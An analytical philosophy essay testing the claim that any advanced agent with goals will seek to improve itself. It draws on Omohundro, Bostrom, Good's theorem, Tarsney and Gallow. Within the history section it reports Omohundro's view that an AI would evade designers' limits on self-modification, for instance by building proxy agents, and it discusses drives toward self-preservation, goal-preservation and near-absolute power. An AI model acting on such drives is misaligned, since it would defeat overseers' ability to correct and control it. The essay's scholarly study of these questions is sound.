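# Must an Advanced Agent with Goals Seek to Improve Itself?

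## The claim, where it comes from, and what its words mean

AI alignment theory studies how to make artificial systems pursue what their makers intend. A long-standing claim in the field is that any sufficiently advanced agent with goals will try to become better at achieving them, whatever the goals are. The everyday objection is that people achieve many goals for years, such as getting to work in the morning, without ever trying to get better at them.

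*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) disputes the claim but presents the reasoning for it fairly. The reasoning is that a capable system with a goal will reach it more readily if it first makes itself more capable, and that it can then do so again. Writers on artificial intelligence developed the argument with machines in mind, but none of its steps depends on the agent being a machine. If the argument is sound, it should also apply to people, companies and animals, so the behavior of a commuter, for example, can count as evidence against it.

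### Goals, agents and self-improvement

A final goal, often called a terminal goal, is something an agent aims at for its own sake. An instrumental goal, or subgoal, is something an agent aims at because it helps with a further goal. For example, a woman might save money so that her son can study medicine. Saving is an instrumental goal, and if she wants her son to do well for no further reason, his doing well is a final goal. If he wins a full scholarship, she no longer has a reason to save for his fees, but she still wants him to do well.

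The same thing can be a goal of both kinds. Many people, for example, learn both because they enjoy it and because it is useful. The claim about self-improvement concerns only instrumental goals. According to the claim, even an agent that didn't value learning for its own sake would seek to improve itself, because doing so would help it get whatever it does want.

A system is a goal-directed agent if an observer can predict its behaviour in new situations by asking what would best achieve some goal. If the bridge on a commuter's usual route closes, an observer can predict that she will take another bridge, even without having seen her do so before. The method fails with a simple thermostat. An observer who thought its goal was a warm room would expect it to do something about an open window, but it only keeps the heating on.

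Much of the literature uses a more demanding notion, the expected-utility maximiser. Such an agent has a utility function U, which assigns each possible outcome *o* a number for how much the agent values it, and a probability P(*o* | *a*) for each outcome given each action *a*. It always picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all outcomes. The commuter is goal-directed, but to be an expected-utility maximiser she would have to choose the best of all the options open to her, which include taking an advanced driving course or a degree in traffic engineering.

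An agent improves itself, in the sense used here, when it deliberately changes itself or creates a successor to increase its ability to achieve goals. An accountant who takes a statistics course to do her job better is improving herself, but a man whose legs grow stronger because he walks to the station is not, since he didn't set out to strengthen them. The claim comes mainly from the work of the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) similarly describes a self-improving AI as a system that understands its own behaviour and can change itself in order to improve.

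The word covers at least three activities. An agent can practise one task, like a chess player who drills endgames and gets better at little else. It can raise its general ability by learning to reason, plan or remember better, which helps with nearly everything it does. Or it can build a more capable successor to do the work instead. Omohundro's favourite example, a robot that values only winning at chess, does all three in *The Future of Computing*, an article he posted in early 2012 on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems. The robot studies chess books and the games of the masters, learns computer science to improve its own algorithms, and designs and builds better physical versions of itself.

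*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* makes finer divisions, with separate headings for better hardware, learning, rewriting code and changes to the goal system, among others. Even the coarse division matters for weighing evidence. Practising scales every day does not mean that a violinist is trying to become more intelligent, and training a successor does not make a firm's present director any better at the job.

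### The history of the claim

Discussions of the claim usually start with the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. His argument is about ability and has no premise about what the machine would want.

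In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) reconstructed Good's reasoning and added the words "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, and Chalmers counted disinclination as one, along with disasters and active prevention. His version therefore sets aside, without ruling out, the possibility that a machine could build a better one but does not care to.

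Omohundro at first assumed that a system would improve itself, and later argued that it would have a drive to do so. In the paper version of *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, he derived four drives from that assumption: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008, he argued that any goal-seeking system will have a drive to model how it works and another to improve itself, and that these and other drives will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

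In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his March 2008 presentation of the paper in Memphis, Omohundro explained the reasoning using the chess robot. The robot can change its own software and hardware, and such a change affects its entire future. If it makes its algorithms more efficient, or learns faster, it performs better from then on, so Omohundro concluded that systems of this sort will be "strongly motivated to try to improve themselves". He added that a change that subtly altered the robot's goals would do equally lasting damage, so the robot would want to understand itself in detail before changing anything.

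In the Memphis talk, Omohundro left little room for the exception "unless explicitly counteracted" in the case of self-improvement. Designers might deny the robot access to its own code, or give it a revulsion against altering that code. He expected the robot to treat the barrier as a problem to solve, and to get round the revulsion by building proxy agents to do the computing it could not bring itself to do. He thought it was hopeless to try to keep such systems from improving themselves. In the 2012 article he was less fatalistic, and suggested giving early systems a value that requires human approval for proposed changes. He also explained there that the drives are economic, meaning that a system does not have to obey them but is at a disadvantage if it doesn't. He applied them to rational animals, people, corporations and political groups with simple goals as well.

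Omohundro (2007) once stated the claim without exception, telling the audience of *Foresight Vision Talk* on November 4 of that year that "any sufficiently advanced AI is going to want to improve itself". He mentioned the proviso about counteracting later in the talk, but attached it to a separate list of drives, such as those towards efficiency and more resources.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its current name, instrumental convergence. The thesis is that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) held that attaining any of several instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His list includes self-preservation and cognitive enhancement. He expected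 cognitive enhancement to emerge as an instrumental goal "for many types of intelligent agent", but described exceptions. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that willpower may or may not resist. He pointed out that people have no drive to file tax returns, though filing one is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies.

His wording varies. In the formal thesis he refers to "many" agents, and in the sentence leading up to it, to "almost any intelligent agent". In the abstract he writes simply that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals "will pursue" similar intermediate ones. None of these versions covers every agent and every goal.

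Recent statements of the claim are also hedged. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will." The reason it gives, also qualified with "probably", is that whatever you want, you can achieve it better by making yourself smarter.

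The claim's hedges are easy to lose in retelling. LessWrong is a community site where people have long discussed these ideas, and its wiki entry *Basic AI drives* opens with a sentence about what "most intelligences" will have. By the end of the same paragraph, the entry states that "all advanced AIs will pursue these instrumental goals". It later lists exceptions, including an AI whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible.

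### What "necessary" can mean

Someone who calls self-improvement a necessary subgoal may mean that rationality requires it, so that an agent with a goal makes a mistake by its own standards if it does not try to improve. Philosophers who study instrumental rationality, the taking of suitable means to one's ends, set a high bar for such requirements. Way observes in the encyclopedia entry *Instrumental Rationality* that rationality does not require a traveller to take every possible route from London to Paris. It requires taking every necessary means and some sufficient means. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person intends to go to Alaska and believes that flying would get her there. If she refuses to fly, she is not obviously incoherent, since she may intend to go by sea. She would be incoherent if she believed that she would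 get there only by forming the intention to fly, and still did not form it.

By that standard, rationality requires an agent to improve itself only if it believes it cannot otherwise reach its goal. Expected-utility theory is stricter, because it requires an agent to take the best option available. The agent must therefore improve itself whenever that is the best option, even if a worse one would also reach its goal.

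"Must" can also mean that the agent cannot achieve its goal without improving itself. Someone who knows no Greek and wants to read Homer in the original has to learn Greek. This is a fact about the world and the task, and it holds whether or not she realizes it.

The remaining meaning is that agents will have the subgoal by default, unless something removes or outweighs it. This is a prediction about behaviour that allows for exceptions, and it does not imply that an agent without the subgoal has reasoned badly.

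None of these writers argues that self-improvement is indispensable to achieving an agent's goals. Bostrom's convergent values raise the chances of success, but an agent could succeed without them, and Omohundro's robot can win games before it changes any of its code. Omohundro's definition of a drive is almost word for word a definition of a default. Benson-Tilsen and Soares read him this way in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, reporting his view as being that advanced systems "would, by default, have incentives" to pursue such subgoals. Bostrom's thesis is also a forecast, but a weaker one, because "likely" and "many" each allow exceptions. The "probably" on the book's website allows for exceptions too.

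The Foresight talk comes closest to stating a rational requirement. In it, Omohundro said that being goal-driven means taking whichever action tends to lead to one's goals more than other actions would, and he presented self-improvement as an extremely valuable action of that sort. On his account, the wish to improve follows from being goal-driven and advanced enough. His later remark that a system need not obey its drives but does worse if it disobeys them falls between the two readings. An expected-utility maximiser never chooses an action that it judges worse overall by its own goals, so the remark amounts to a requirement for that agent, but it only describes a disadvantage for any other.

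Critics do not always target the same meaning either. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, discusses a related instrumental goal, keeping one's final goals unchanged. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take "a required means" to any goal it has. *How it could not be instrumental to preserve any goal*, a comment defending that paper, grants that keeping a goal normally makes achieving it more probable, and denies only that dropping it is irrational. An objection of this kind can refute the claim that a goal is required without refuting the claim that agents pursue it by default.

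The strict universal claim, that every sufficiently advanced agent with goals will seek to improve itself, is therefore stronger than what Omohundro or Bostrom wrote in their papers, though Omohundro did once say it aloud about AI. A single clear counterexample would refute it. The default version allows any number of exceptions as long as they are unusual, but the commuter is a problem for it because she is an ordinary case.

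Under either version, the argument has two parts, which Bostrom joined with the words "implying that". The usefulness claim is that being more able would help an agent achieve its goals, in most situations and for most goals. The pursuit claim is that, for most goals, an agent with that goal will try to become more able.

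## Why greater ability is useful for almost any goal

Spelled out in full, the argument that an agent with a goal will try to improve itself has six premises:

1. The agent has a goal that reaches into the future.
2. It will make further choices that affect how well it achieves the goal.
3. Greater ability would make those choices better.
4. It can gain that ability at an acceptable cost and risk.
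5. It recognises all this.
6. It acts on what it recognises.

The usefulness claim depends only on the first three premises. Premise 4 adds that the improvement's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and premises 5 and 6 complete the argument for the pursuit claim.

Two of the six premises are nearly true by definition. Premise 3 is if "ability" means the ability to achieve one's goals, because a change that didn't help would not count as a gain in ability. Premise 6 is if the agent is an expected-utility maximiser, which by definition picks the option it judges best. For other agents, premise 6 is an empirical claim, and it is often false. For example, many people are sure that learning to touch-type would save them time overall but never learn.

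Premise 3 also becomes a factual claim once "ability" means something an observer could measure separately, such as memory or skill at reasoning. Bostrom holds that better reasoning tends to bring better decisions, but he describes a case in which it hardly matters. If a person's probabilities break the rules of probability theory, a shrewd bookmaker can sell her a set of bets that each look favourable to her but together guarantee a loss. Making her probabilities consistent would make her more rational, but if she never bets or doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, she loses little by leaving them as they are. Bostrom adds that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own.

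The other premises are factual, and each of them fails for some agents. Someone who wants only to enjoy the song now playing has no goal that extends far enough into the future. The sea squirt larva, which Bostrom mentions in a footnote, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. It then has few choices left that a brain could improve. A squirrel would find more of its buried nuts if it had a better memory, but it presumably doesn't know this. Cost and risk vary from one improvement to another, and no definition can determine them.

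### "Barely more than a tautology"

LessWrong readers debated the core of this reasoning in the comments on *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). The dialogue was between Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an AI safety non-profit, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel had objected that Omohundro's case for the drives rested on evolutionary ideas. He thought it might hold for a population of separate AIs competing for resources but seemed to fail otherwise.

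One commenter replied that the drives follow from what "intelligence" and "goals" mean, even without competition. Whatever its goals, an AI knows that it will be trying to achieve them in the future and that it will do so more effectively if it is smarter. The commenter called this "barely more than a tautology" but said it was enough to show that the AI will think self-improvement is good. If becoming smarter is too difficult, slow or expensive, the AI will still think it is good but won't prioritize it.

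Premise 3 is the near-tautology in this reply. The commenter also assumes that the AI will still be pursuing the same goals later and that it knows its success will depend on how smart it is, neither of which is true by definition. The concession about the resources self-improvement requires leaves premise 4 open. The commenter supports that premise only with an intuition that AIs will find self-improvement easy and need few resources for it until they are well above human level. The commenter says that how true this is depends on how many good refinements the human developers have left undiscovered and how much extra hardware would help.

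Another reader objected that people can turn down the playing strength of chess software, and that an AI won't care about becoming smarter unless someone makes it care. A chess program set to a weak level indeed does nothing to restore its strength. But an ordinary chess program doesn't represent itself as a player whose strength will affect future games, so it doesn't meet the premise about recognition that the defender's reasoning assumes.

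### Good's theorem

Decision theorists have proved a version of premise 3 for one kind of gain, better information. The best-known proof is by I. J. Good, the statistician who predicted the intelligence explosion. Good published it in a three-page note in 1967 to answer a puzzle raised by the philosopher A. J. Ayer (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). A bettor might work out a horse's chances from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and many others. On the theory of probability that Ayer was criticising, both probabilities are correct relative to the evidence used. The puzzle is why she should prefer to bet on the one based on more evidence.

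I. J. Good proved that if making an observation does not itself lower an agent's utility, the expected utility of observing and then choosing is at least as great as that of choosing straight away. Before him, Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s in notes he never published, Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage had independently proved the theorem in 1954.

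For example, suppose a prize worth 10 is behind one of two doors, and the agent may open only one. The prize is behind the red door with probability 0.6 and behind the blue door with probability 0.4. Without help, the agent should open the red door, which has an expected payoff of 6.

Now suppose a forecaster offers free advice and is right 80% of the time, whichever door hides the prize. In 100 rounds, the prize will be behind the red door about 60 times, and the forecaster will be right in about 48 of them. It will be behind the blue door about 40 times, and the forecaster will be right in about 32. An agent that follows the advice therefore wins about 80 rounds in 100, an expected payoff of 8.

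A forecaster who is right only 60% of the time does not improve the agent's expected payoff. In 100 rounds, the forecaster names the blue door about 48 times, and is right in 24 of those rounds and wrong in 24. Hearing "blue" therefore gives the agent no reason to switch from red, and its expected payoff stays at 6.

The proof compares two ways of adding up the same numbers. For the forecaster who is right 80% of the time, the table shows how much each combination of advice and action contributes to the expected payoff. For example, the probability that the forecaster says "red" and the prize is behind the red door is 0.48, so opening the red door on that advice contributes 4.8.

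| | Open red | Open blue |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster says "red" | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Forecaster says "blue" | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Total | 6 | 4 |

An agent without the advice has to choose a whole column, and the better column is worth 6. An agent with the advice can choose the best entry in each row, which gives 4.8 + 3.2 = 8. In general, if *f*(*k*, *j*) is the entry for message *k* and act *j*, the agent with the advice gets the sum over *k* of the largest *f*(*k*, *j*), and the agent without it gets the largest column sum. The first amount is never smaller than the second, because an agent choosing row by row can still pick the same column every time. The two are equal when a single act is best, or tied for best, whatever the message.

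Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain the same point with taxes. If a government chooses the tax regime that maximises income in each state separately, total income will be at least as high as under any single regime for the whole country. They also stress that the informed agent does better only in expectation. A racing tip can mislead a bettor into losing money she would otherwise have kept.

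The doors example also shows that expected payoff may not rise steadily with ability. Suppose the agent makes the forecast using its own judgement, which it could train. Going from 50% accuracy to 60% would gain it nothing, but going from 60% to 80% would raise its expected payoff by 2. So an agent may benefit from a large improvement but not from a modest one, even if the modest one takes no resources.

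### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only to free information, and Ahmed and Salow count time and lost opportunities as costs as well as money. It therefore doesn't imply that someone should read everything on a subject before writing about it. The theorem also assumes that observing something doesn't change it. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is, which uses it up.

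A further assumption, which matters more for self-improvement, is that the agent is certain it will draw the correct conclusions from what it learns and then choose the best act by its present standards. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain, which will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner has no reason to want the experiment. People who look out of the window before a walk can usually assume they will still be sensible afterwards, but an agent that rewrites its own reasoning can't, because it is changing what will make its later choices.

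The theorem also has limits within decision theory. Skyrms explains that it fails in Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory, where an act's value depends partly on what the act is evidence for. Bradley and Steele (2016) argue in *Can free evidence be bad?* that it does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires. Bostrom adds that, in the usual models, agents cannot see into one another's minds and do not value knowledge or ignorance for its own sake. Schwarz describes further cases of harmful free information in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, such as a plot summary that spoils a crime novel.

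### From information to better thinking

Good's theorem as stated is about evidence that arrives from outside, but an agent that improves its mind may receive no new evidence. Later work extends the theorem toward this case. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to evidence that makes something more probable but not certain. Skyrms went further and considered an agent that will only think about a subject, without observing anything new.

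He found that the theorem still holds if the agent trusts the process in this sense. If it learned now that thinking would leave it 90% confident of something, it would regard 90% as the right level of confidence, and likewise for every other figure. Its present confidence therefore equals the average of its possible future levels of confidence, weighted by how likely each is.

For example, the agent in front of the doors might expect a 56% chance that hard thinking will leave it about 86% confident that the prize is behind the red door, and a 44% chance that it will end up about 27% confident. Its average confidence is still 60%. But in the first case it will open the red door, with an expected payoff of about 8.6, and in the second the blue door, with an expected payoff of about 7.3. The average payoff is about 8, the same as with the good forecaster. Thinking has the same value as advice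 here because it can lead the agent to a different door.

This is the closest Good's reasoning comes to proving that a better mind is useful. It applies to an agent that is sure thinking will improve its beliefs without changing its goals, and that can think without using up time or other resources.

### Ability as a wider set of options

Greater ability can mean having more available acts as well as knowing more. A woman who learns to swim, for example, can do something she couldn't do before. Good's theorem doesn't cover this kind of gain, because it keeps the list of available acts fixed. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) uses a framework that covers both kinds. He studies power, by which he means the ability to influence how probable different outcomes are.

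Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points, chance determines it at others, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy is a plan for every choice in the tree. Each strategy assigns a probability to every outcome, and Tarsney calls this assignment a lottery. An agent's abilities at a given point are the set of lotteries that its strategies can produce from there onwards.

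Tarsney asks what agents would choose whatever their goals. He imagines an expected-utility maximiser with a randomly generated utility function. He doesn't specify how the function is generated, but sets three conditions meant to express ignorance of the agent's goals. The process must treat all outcomes alike, so that swapping the utilities of two outcomes makes a function no more or less likely. It must not exclude any range of utility functions. And there must be zero probability that the agent values all outcomes equally, since such an agent would in effect have no goals. Tarsney also assumes that the agent picks at random between equally good options and is certain that its utilities will not change.

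He then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. A ranking of situations is weakly convergent if a random agent, offered two situations, is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each definition must hold for every way of generating utility functions that meets the three conditions.

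The simplest way to compare power is by inclusion. One situation gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery that the other offers and at least one more. Tarsney's Proposition 1 is that power in this sense is strictly but not absolutely convergent. Suppose one drinks machine offers tea and coffee, and another offers tea, coffee and juice. If no two drinks are ever tied, a third of random agents like juice best, and they choose the second machine. The rest are no better or worse off with the extra option, because they can get their favourite from either machine, so half of them choose the second one too. A random agent therefore chooses the machine with more drinks two times out of three.

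The stricter comparison is interiority. It requires that, starting from any lottery in the smaller set, the agent could shift a little probability from any outcome to any other and still have a lottery in the larger set. Tarsney proves that this kind of power is absolutely convergent (Proposition 2). The proof starts with the lottery the agent likes best in the smaller set and moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The resulting lottery is strictly better, and it is in the larger set.

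Suppose now that both machines offer all three drinks but are unreliable. The old one serves the ordered drink half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The new one serves the ordered drink 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Anyone with any preference among the drinks does better with the new machine. Many ordinary skills are like this, since a skilled agent more often achieves what it attempts, whatever that is.

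Tarsney points out that an agent will also accept some loss or risk to gain power of this second kind. How much depends on what it wants. An agent that cares only about getting juice would accept up to about a 44% risk of being handed coffee for the chance to use the new machine instead of the old one. An agent that likes juice and tea equally and dislikes coffee would accept only about 21%.

### Where self-improvement fits

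Tarsney treats cognitive self-improvement as a way of gaining information, because a better mind can extract more from the evidence it already has. An agent can ignore free information and act as it would have without it, so the set of lotteries it can choose from either grows or stays the same.

The two doors illustrate both possibilities, although they have only two outcomes, winning and losing, and Tarsney assumes at least three. Without advice, the agent can give itself any chance of winning between 40% and 60% by opening blue, opening red or choosing at random between them. The forecaster who is right 80% of the time widens this range to between 20% and 80%, since the agent can follow the advice or do the opposite. The agent therefore benefits whether it wants to win the prize or avoid winning it. The forecaster who is right 60% of the time doesn't change the range.

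For cognitive self-improvement in general, Tarsney's reasoning guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose it as to decline it. Tarsney's stronger propositions apply when the improvement adds to what the agent can bring about. All-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power might help the agent achieve more of every possible end, but Tarsney warns that supposing so takes quite a bit of idealisation.

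Tarsney also answers the objection that results like these are trivial. The philosopher Gallow had argued that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney accepts that his first two propositions are elementary but denies that they are tautologies. They imply that agents will run risks for power, which supports him, because this predicts how agents will choose between power and something else they want, and a definition of "ability" alone would not.

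### Trade-offs

The more serious limitation, which Tarsney acknowledges, is that real agents rarely if ever face options that either comparison can rank. Most choices, and perhaps all, involve trade-offs, because each option closes off something that another leaves open. An accountant who spends a year studying statistics cannot spend that year building up her client list. The lotteries available to her after the course do not include everything she could have had otherwise, so neither inclusion nor interiority ranks the two options. Tarsney defends the results as idealisations and compares them to Good's theorem, which is informative even though information is almost never literally free.

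He also tries looser definitions that ignore which particular outcomes an agent can bring about. One situation counts as more powerful if its lotteries would include the other's after some relabelling of the outcomes. These definitions rank more pairs of situations, but the conclusions are weaker. With inclusion, a random agent is only guaranteed to be at least as likely to choose the more powerful situation as the other. With interiority, it is more likely to choose the more powerful situation, but no longer certain to.

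Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of situations and always predict which one random agents would choose. His proof compares the power to prevent a bad outcome with the power to promote a good one. Suppose there are four equally likely outcomes. The first power lets an agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest prefers the first power, because the second leaves a 1/6 chance of the outcome it dreads. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent to the rest prefers the second, because it gives a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3.

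The same holds for abilities. Whether an agent should become more careful or more daring depends on what it wants, and the fact that ability is useful doesn't settle the choice. Someone who doesn't know the agent's goals cannot predict which ability it will develop, or whether it will work on its goals directly instead.

Tarsney expects the trade-offs to matter less for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Bostrom describes a similar special case, in which an agent with fairly unbounded goals could become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it likes. Such an agent would place a very high value on becoming smarter. Tarsney thinks that in a world of many agents, where none can hope for anything like absolute power and seeking it is risky, the fact that power is useful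 for almost any goal may be relatively little help in predicting what agents will do.

For an expected-utility maximiser with almost any goal, improvement that is free and safe is never worse than staying the same, and it is often better. This is much of what defenders of the usefulness claim want. Improvement is safe if the agent can be sure that it will keep reasoning well and pursuing the same goals. Even Goertzel accepted that some instrumental values help with a wide range of goals, though he told Muehlhauser in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) that he did not see how this justified concluding that many agents would pursue them.

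## Whether being useful means being pursued

In stating the instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom uses the words "implying that" to move from the claim that certain things are useful to agents to the claim that agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, argues that this is a bad inference and separates two claims: that it would probably be valuable for an agent to have technology, resources and so on, and that it would probably be rational for the agent to pursue them. Gallow finds the first claim plausible for some of the items on Bostrom's list, but only the second predicts anything about what an agent will do.

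He offers himself as a counterexample. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the wealth isn't worth more to him than the time it would take to get it, and he would probably fail anyway. Whether it makes sense to pursue something depends on how much time and effort the attempt would take, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be and what else the agent could be doing. The same is true of self-improvement, so the first three of the six premises set out earlier do not guarantee the fourth, that the agent can gain the ability without giving up or risking too much.

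Gallow thinks the word "incentivised" helps to hide the gap. Saying that an agent has an incentive to become smarter can mean that it would benefit from being smarter, or that it would do well to try. People often establish the first and then conclude that the agent will probably try.

Some people have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligence would pursue what is useful to it, because resources, technology and cognitive enhancement would cost it much less than they cost a human. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs will be low is assuming something about the agent's desires. Bostrom's argument is supposed to work without such assumptions.

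The reply is only partly convincing. An agent's desires affect how much it minds spending an hour on learning, but not how many hours it needs. An Italian speaker learns Spanish faster than someone who speaks only Japanese, whatever either of them wants. But a more able agent can also get more other work done in an hour, so each hour of study sets that work back further. Improvement becomes more worthwhile only if learning speeds up more than the other work does, which is not guaranteed.

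### Random desires and a fixed decision

Besides the billionaire example, Gallow tests the second half of the thesis directly, using an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown.

Gallow calls each way things might turn out, for all Sia knows, a world. He represents her desires as a function *D* that gives each world *W* a higher number the better it satisfies her. He spreads probabilities over all such functions in a way that favours no particular kind of desire. Under these probabilities, every world satisfies Sia equally well on average, and each is as likely to beat that average by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. An observer who learns how much she values some worlds learns nothing about how much she values the others.

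Gallow then specifies a decision by listing *n* available acts and how likely each is to lead to each world. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility. If the probability that her desires lead her to a given act is above 1/*n*, he counts that act as convergent in a weak sense. In a choice among ten acts, one that Sia takes 15% of the time would pass this test, although she would usually do something else.

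Gallow's worlds include what Sia does as well as what results from it, because a real agent can care about both. If she wants to calculate digits of pi, she might prefer not to take any time away from calculating. When worlds are this detailed, every act is uniquely best for infinitely many possible desires. Gallow says this does not refute Bostrom, who claims only that agents are likely to pursue the items on his list.

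The central result, Gallow's Proposition 3, is that in any one-off decision, random desires are as likely to favour one act over another as the reverse. If the only options are to improve or not to improve, each is therefore equally likely. With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others, but each of the *n* acts has a probability of at least 1/2^(*n*−1), which is 25% for three acts.

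### Three biases, none of them towards self-improvement

Suppose Sia has three options. Two are ordinary acts, each certain to lead to a particular world. The third is to make herself smarter. She can't foresee what she will then decide to do, so she gives two further worlds a probability of one half each. Suppose also that the value of every world is drawn from the same bell curve.

The expected utility of getting smarter is the average of two independent values. Averages tend to lie nearer the middle than single values do, so getting smarter is less often the best or the worst option than either of the other two. Sia chooses it about 30% of the time and each of the others about 35% of the time. If she compared it with just one of the others, she would prefer it half the time.

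This is an instance of the first bias Gallow finds, towards acts that leave less to chance. He measures this by squaring the probabilities an act gives to the different worlds, adding them up and taking the square root. The result is 1 for each ordinary act and about 0.71 for getting smarter. When desires follow a bell curve, Sia is more likely to choose an act with a higher figure.

Gallow sees no reason to think that cognitive enhancement generally leaves less to chance. If anything, he thinks it leaves more, because Sia won't know what kinds of choices she will make afterwards. That is plausible for a large gain in general intelligence, but less so for practice at a single task. A surgeon who rehearses an operation makes its outcome more predictable, so a bias towards leaving less to chance could favour practice while counting against a large gain in general intelligence.

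The second bias is towards keeping one's present desires. In Gallow's example, Sia can keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or she can change them so that she will certainly choose *a*. If she keeps them, she gets whichever outcome she now values more, either keeping her desires and getting *a* or keeping them and getting *b*. She will change them only if she values changing and getting *a* above both. If all three values come from the same distribution, that happens one time in three. This bias works against any self-improvement that might alter an agent's goals.

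Gallow's third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. For example, Sia is offered five prizes, one a day. Each day she can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next, but she must take the last if she has refused the others. She will take the first only if she likes it best of the five, so she waits on the first day 80% of the time. The extra drink on Tarsney's second machine attracts random agents for the same reason.

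Of the biases, this one comes closest to supporting self-improvement, because new abilities often bring new choices. But Gallow warns that it favours acts that make further choices possible, even if they do not guarantee any. In one of his cases, Sia can end the game safely or play Russian roulette, and each time she survives, she faces the same choice again. With random desires, she is more likely to pull the trigger than one might expect, because she may survive to make further choices. A dangerous experiment on her own mind could attract her for the same reason. Training also takes time, which leaves her with fewer other choices.

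Gallow concludes that he has found no bias towards cognitive enhancement as such. He acknowledges that this conclusion is limited, because he assigns probabilities to desires but knows no natural way to assign them to decisions. He can therefore show that there are decisions in which a random agent is no more likely to improve itself than not, which Bostrom's thesis allows, but he can't say how common they are.

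### Can the model represent self-improvement?

When Gallow (2023) posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, a LessWrong reader objected that none of his models includes an action like those on Bostrom's list. An agent improves itself to be in a better position for later decisions, and a one-off decision isn't followed by any.

The reader's example has a million steps. One plan is to make a million small changes. Another is to spend the first step improving technology and then make 999,999 changes, each ten times as large. Extended to whole plans, Proposition 3 implies that random desires favour each plan over the other equally often. But the important question is whether the best of *all* the plans begins with an improvement. The reader thought it nearly always would, which is compatible with any two particular plans being evenly matched.

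Gallow answered that two of the biases he had identified would have opposite effects here. If improving opens up more choices, more plans begin with it, which favors improving, but those plans are also less predictable, which counts against it. He did not know which effect would be stronger. The reader then proposed removing both biases by making every result certain and keeping the number of available actions the same with or without the improvement.

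In a miniature version, an agent has three turns to move a marker that starts at 0 on a number line. On the first turn it can step left, step right or train. On the other two it must step left or right. Each step is one place long, or three if the agent has trained. The marker can finish on 3, 1 or −1 if the agent steps right first, on −3, −1 or 1 if it steps left first, and on 6, 0 or −6 if it trains first.

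The table shows how likely each first move is for agents with different kinds of desires. Agents choose at random between equally good moves.

| What the agent cares about | Train | Step left | Step right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sequence of moves, each valued independently | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Only the final place, each valued independently | 3/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 |
| Getting as far as possible in one direction | 1 | 0 | 0 |
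| Finishing on 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The top row follows Gallow's assumptions. Each of the twelve possible sequences of moves is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. Four of them begin with training, so the probability that the agent trains is 1/3, or 1/*n*. The probability would be the same even if training made the steps a thousand places long.

The objection is therefore right about what Gallow's paper contains, but adding self-improvement to his model does not by itself produce a bias towards it. This result assumes that Sia's values for different worlds are unrelated, however similar the worlds are. Other readers of the draft criticized that assumption, arguing that an agent can be expected to value similar worlds similarly. The objector's own example drew random desires in a way that can build in this similarity. If values change slowly enough along the number line, the best place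 will usually be at one end, and the agent will usually train.

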